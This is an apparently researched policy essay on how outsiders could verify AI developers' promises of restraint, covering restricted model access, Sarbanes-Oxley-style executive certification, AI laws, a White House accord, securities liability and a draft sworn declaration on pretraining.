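> From 1 January to 30 June, the company will not let any person or organisation outside the attached list of testers use Model X or receive its weights or outputs. No government, subsidiary, contractor or cloud partner is exempt. Model X means the weights filed with the auditor, any version made from them (whatever its name or safeguards), and any model trained on their outputs. Testers may use Model X only to assess its risks. The company will tell the auditor before adding a tester, and will keep all access records until a year after the period ends.

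Under this definition, the public and restricted forms of a model count as one model, and a lightly retrained version is still the same model even if it has a new number. The list of testers also has to name the company's own staff who test the model, because otherwise a company could call all its employees testers. The Mythos Preview system card, published weeks after Anthropic had opened the model to internal use, includes outputs from "a variety of Anthropic staff who have been testing the model".

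The word "outputs" matters because a developer can sell a model's work without giving anyone access to the model. Anthropic's security product, Claude Security, now runs on Mythos 5.2, so its customers benefit from a model they may not be able to use directly. Read strictly, the clause would also have stopped OpenAI from posting its 722 manuscripts. The drafters could exempt results that a company publishes to everyone at the same time, since such publication is visible and gives no customer a private advantage.

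Many developers will want to keep supplying partners, and they should openly make a narrower promise instead of making a broad one and interpreting it loosely. They could promise "no general release" and set a maximum number of outside organisations with access. Each month, the company would publish how many companies, public bodies and testers had access, in which countries, and how many tokens the model had generated for each group, and it would give the auditor their names. If Anthropic had capped Project Glasswing at 60 organisations in April, outsiders would have seen it reach the limit and known that the June expansion needed a new decision. A false figure would also be a specific misstatement, which could have legal consequences if investors had relied on it.

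Classified customers need to be addressed separately. Either an auditor with clearance checks them and confirms the total, or the company states that its promise does not cover them. Excluding them would disappoint a foreign government, but the government would at least know that it had to find out about classified customers by other means.

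## Sworn statements: executive certification from accounting to AI

When a developer uses a model briefly in-house or supplies it for classified use, outsiders may have little evidence except the developer's own denial. Without a penalty for lying, a company that had broken its promise would issue the same denial as one that had kept it. Lawmakers have tried to make such statements more credible by having a named executive sign them and punishing the executive if they are false. The United States has done this with company accounts since 2002.

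### What a signature adds

Having to sign gives the executive a reason to ask questions first, because they could go to prison over something others in the company hid. Some breaches should come to light inside the company as a result, before the certificate is signed. Signing also makes lying a separate offence, which matters a lot for AI because most of what developers promise not to do is legal. If Anthropic started a pretraining run in December, it would commit no crime, but its chief executive might commit one by falsely certifying that there had been no such run.

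A signed statement also gives staff something definite to report. An engineer who worked on a training run in December and then reads a signed denial of it has evidence of a specific false claim, rather than only an opinion that the company is reckless.

Certification has better coverage than inspection, because inspectors mostly check the places they know about, while an executive may know about data centres that no inspector has heard of. Certification's weak point is sensitivity, which depends on whether the executive knows about the breach and is willing to lie.

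Suppose again that 20 out of 100 developers are breaking their promise. If half of the offenders refuse to sign, and four honest developers also refuse because their lawyers are cautious, then 10 of the 86 signatories are offenders, or about 12%. Among the 14 that refuse, 71% are offenders. But if 18 of the 20 offenders sign, about 19% of signatories are offenders, and outsiders learn almost nothing from the certificate.

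Some people hoped that signing would itself make people more honest. Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported in 2012 that people were more truthful when they signed a form at the top instead of the bottom, and government agencies adopted the idea. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (2020), by Kristal and colleagues, including all five original authors, found no effect in five experiments with 4,559 people or in a direct replication with 1,235. The journal retracted the 2012 paper after other researchers found signs of fabricated data. These experiments only varied where people signed, so they don't show that signing is useless, but they do suggest relying on the penalty for a false statement and the search done before signing instead of the act of signing.

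### What Sarbanes-Oxley requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed amid accounting scandals. Two sections of the act require a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its annual and quarterly reports.

| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they certify | They have read the report and know of nothing materially false or misleading in it. They have set up controls that bring important information to them, and have assessed those controls. They have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. | The report meets the legal reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's finances. |
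| Penalty | Civil action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including fines and bans from running listed companies | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison for knowingly certifying a false report, or $5 million and 20 years if the act was wilful |

A company can often pay an executive's legal costs, but it can't serve the prison sentence.

The chief executive of a large company can't personally check its accounts, so many companies use sub-certification. The manager of each division signs a statement about that division's figures, often after collecting similar statements from the people below them. Executives set up this chain to protect themselves, although the act doesn't require it. It also makes people throughout the company responsible for asking questions.

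### HealthSouth

HealthSouth, an Alabama company that ran rehabilitation hospitals, overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion over several years. Its founder, Richard Scrushy, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, including all five of the company's former chief financial officers, who testified against him. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had run the fraud and hidden it from him. In June 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

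A conviction under section 906 requires proof that the signatory knew the report was false. Sub-certificates can make this harder to prove, because a chief executive can produce signed assurances from subordinates. In 2009 an Alabama judge, applying the lower standard of proof used in civil cases, found that Scrushy had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

Certification may still have helped to end the fraud. The SEC's complaint of March 2003 alleged that senior officers, worried about the certificates due in August 2002, had raised the problem with Scrushy. According to the complaint, he agreed to stop insisting on inflated earnings but then certified the existing false figures. Weston Smith, the finance chief who had also signed, went to the authorities in March 2003 and pleaded guilty to false certification, the first conviction of its kind.

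Prosecutors have seldom used section 906 since then. The SEC has had more success in civil cases, where it can also recover executives' pay without proving that they knew of any misconduct. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, returned $2.8 million in bonuses and share profits after the company restated its accounts, although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the misconduct.

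### Whether certification changed reporting

Just before the act passed, the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. The deadline for most was 14 August 2002, and some missed it. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem compared companies that certified with those that didn't. They found no meaningful difference in how the market treated them, possibly because investors already knew which accounts to distrust.

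Hirtle (2006) found that the shares of 42 bank holding companies under the same order rose unusually when they certified. Banks' loans are hard for outsiders to value, so investors may have learned more from a signature at a bank than from one at a shop or a factory. If so, they could learn even more from a signature covering an AI company's unreleased models. But 42 companies in a single summer when investors were nervous are weak evidence, and a rise in share prices shows only that investors felt reassured.

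Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) examined company reports from 1987 to 2005. They found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies relied less on accounting judgements to make their earnings look better and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The act also changed auditing and much else, so the study can't isolate the effect of certification. Still, an AI developer that has to certify its pretraining might similarly move the work into reinforcement learning.

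The effect of the act's requirement to test internal controls is easier to isolate, because companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors were initially exempt. Iliev (2010) compared companies on either side of that threshold. Companies that had to comply reported earnings more cautiously but paid much higher audit fees, and for small companies the cost outweighed the benefit. Leading AI developers are large enough that such a cost would matter little to them.

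There is better evidence that employees help expose fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and found that employees exposed 17% of the cases with an outside detector, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41%. The SEC now pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million, so an employee who can show that a certified statement to investors was false may have a financial reason to come forward.

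### What AI developers already have to state

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or their compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

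New York's RAISE Act follows California's text closely and takes effect in January 2027. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

| Rule | Statement about internal use | Maximum penalty for the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | How it manages the risks, with regular summaries to the state | $1 million per violation |
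| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | For models it puts on the market, how it has used them and expects to, including to develop other models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three places, the company is liable and no named executive has to certify the statement. The penalties differ greatly. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, it took in revenue equal to California's maximum fine about every eight minutes. The EU could fine it about $1 billion based on its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone.

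These laws mostly require a developer to describe how it manages risk, not to state that it refrained from anything. A company could use a new model for capabilities research on the first day, report this accurately and comply with all three laws. But if it had written a 14-day wait into its California framework, falsely claiming to have waited would break the law.

California's law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used less than that for most of its 2026 models, which suggests that many of them fall outside the definition. The state must review the definition every year from 2027.

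The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Republican Jay Obernolte, would go further by requiring developers to accept embedded evaluators, and OpenAI supports it, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators can't change a company's behaviour unless somebody can also compel it to fix what they find.

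### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page agreement. Two news reports each use half of its title. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". A report in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (2026), gives the full title in Chinese.

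Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord does not commit them to stop or delay anything. The closest commitment is to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

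Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it sets no penalty for companies that break it. A company that publicly signed the accord and then ignored it might still violate consumer-protection law by deceiving its customers. But Duball points out that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

The accord originally had no deadlines either. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed in December to appoint their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a first board committee review by then. Outsiders can at least confirm whether a company has hired an auditor. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and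 no executive has to sign for the results.

### Restraint as a claim to investors

Securities law already punishes false statements, including those about AI. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. Securities law became much more relevant to promises of restraint in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, updated the document that describes the company to investors. Rijo reports that it added a warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A further amendment on 10 November said Anthropic had met the definition, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

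This was franker than the company's August risk report, which METR had criticised for understating the speed-up. Liability may be part of the reason, but Anthropic's models had also improved, and METR had published its own estimate between the two documents. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false registration statement without proving the company knew it was false. The directors and underwriters are liable too unless they can show they investigated properly. The SEC doesn't vouch for the contents, as the cover of the filing warns.

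However, the filing promised little restraint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October version as saying that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow down alone. Weeks later, Anthropic delayed its own pretraining. The delay is compatible with the filing because companies change their plans, but for the same reason, rivals can't rely much on a statement about plans.

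Now that Anthropic is listed, its executives will have to certify its annual and quarterly reports under Sarbanes-Oxley. Section 302 covers the whole report, not only the accounts. If a report stated that the company had begun no large pretraining run before January, its chief executive and finance chief would be certifying that statement too. Private companies such as OpenAI don't file these certified reports, although they can also be liable for lying to people who buy their shares.

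Several rules limit what securities law can do for anyone checking a promise:

- US law gives listed companies considerable protection for statements about the future, such as "we will not train before January", if they come with suitable warnings. "We did not train before January" is a statement of fact and gets no such protection.
- Courts often dismiss general claims such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague for an investor to rely on.
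- In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't break the main anti-fraud rule, although a misleading half-truth can. A company that says nothing about its training has therefore made no false claim about it.
- Investors can usually recover damages only if they lost money. Secret training might raise the share price, so they may have no claim until the truth comes out and the price falls.

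The last rule matters most to rivals and foreign governments. They can lose a great deal from a secret training run, but securities law exists to protect investors. The SEC can act before investors lose money if it learns of the lie and thinks it was important to investors.

### A model declaration

A developer could make a much more useful statement at the end of each period. This draft covers a promise not to pretrain a large model.

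> 1. **Scope.** Neither the company nor anyone acting for it, including subsidiaries, contractors and cloud partners, ran pretraining that used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Jobs that shared weights or passed them on count as one.
> 2. **Period.** This is true of every hour from 1 January to 31 March 2027, on every chip the company owned, rented or could use.
> 3. **Search.** Before signing, I obtained written statements from everyone listed in Annex A, including all pretraining staff and the heads of computing, finance and security. Internal auditors compared our chip logs with invoices and power bills. They could not account for 1.2% of chip-hours.
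> 4. **Exceptions.** Annex B lists every training job above 10²³ FLOP, every person who refused to sign or qualified their statement, and every unresolved question.
> 5. **Records.** The company will keep the logs, staff statements and saved weights for five years. The outside auditor already holds a copy of the logs.
> 6. **Knowledge.** After this search I know of no breach, and I have asked nobody to keep information from me. If I learn of a breach, I will tell the outside auditor within three days.

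The scope clause adds linked jobs together so that the company can't get around it by splitting one large run into ten small ones. The period clause covers "every hour" because a company can easily arrange for a statement about a single date to be true. Before Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the bank moved up to about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet around the end of each quarter, which made its debts look smaller on the dates it reported.

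The search clause requires the executive to state how much of the computing work remains unexplained. For the 100,000-chip fleet in the earlier example, 1.2% of 90 days' work is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to hide three runs at the limit. Readers could see that the search had not ruled out a breach, and the executive would not have to claim that it had. The unexplained share would have to fall to about 0.3% to be too small for even one such run. The records clause makes missing evidence a breach in itself, to keep developers from ending up like Iraq, which had destroyed its weapons without keeping proof.

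The company and the executive should be liable for different parts of the certification. The company would be liable if either of the first two clauses were false, even by mistake, much as it is for a registration statement. The executive would face criminal charges only for knowingly false statements in the other four. If executives had to personally guarantee that nothing had happened anywhere, many honest ones would refuse to sign, and a refusal would no longer be strong evidence of wrongdoing.

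### Wilful ignorance

An executive could try Scrushy's defence and say that nobody had mentioned the training run. American courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) the defendant must have believed that the fact was probably true and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so an executive who merely never asked may not be liable.

The declaration partly avoids this problem by making the executive certify the search. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove what the executive knew about a hidden run if they could show that the finance chief never gave the statement listed in Annex A. An executive might still deliberately ask only people who knew nothing, so the auditor should be able to add names.

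Written statements also make it easy to ask everyone. In the earlier interview example, 40 people in a department of 200 knew about a forbidden run. If all 200 had to sign, and each of the 40 had only a 5% chance of refusing to sign a false denial, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 87%. This assumes they decide independently, which is generous, since HealthSouth's executives kept a fraud going together for years. Staff who sign a form every quarter may also stop reading it.

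### Vague terms

Executives can honestly sign the same vague statement and mean different things by it. The heads of four leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace on 12 September 2026, but Berkowitz (2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*) pointed out that they had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. Without an agreed definition, no prosecutor could show that an executive had falsely certified that a company went slowly. Certifying Anthropic's promise not to use a new model for research "aimed at" better models would raise a similar problem, because the signatory could dispute what the research was aimed at.

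Even clear questions leave room for evasion. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts. The producer replied that his company had once had one, but did not mention his own. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true. A law on AI declarations should therefore forbid misleading statements as well as false ones, as California's does. The draft also sets its limit in FLOP and requires the company to list every job that uses at least a tenth of that limit, so the auditor can question borderline cases.

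A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to stop training, as Semafor reported, and by July 2026 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. A certificate of compliance with "our policy" would mean something different after each revision. The draft avoids this by stating the limit itself, and a developer that wanted a different limit would have to announce it before the period began.

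### Signatories beyond the court's reach

The threat of prison does little to deter an executive who lives in a country that won't extradite them. A government could require foreign developers to name a signatory who lives within its jurisdiction, but a local manager may know little about training at headquarters. The government could instead make access to its market or its chips depend on a deposit, which the developer would lose if the declaration proved false. Given the earlier figures for random monthly visits, the deposit would have to be at least $3.8 billion to deter a two-week breach worth $1 billion.

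Neither measure works well if a developer's own government wants the developer to break the rules. Soviet diplomats passed on denials about Biopreparat that some of them knew were false, and their government was never going to prosecute them. A state that ordered a secret training run could also order an executive to sign a false declaration, and promise the executive protection. Other governments would then have to rely on their own intelligence, or on an employee who left the country and could say which clauses were false.
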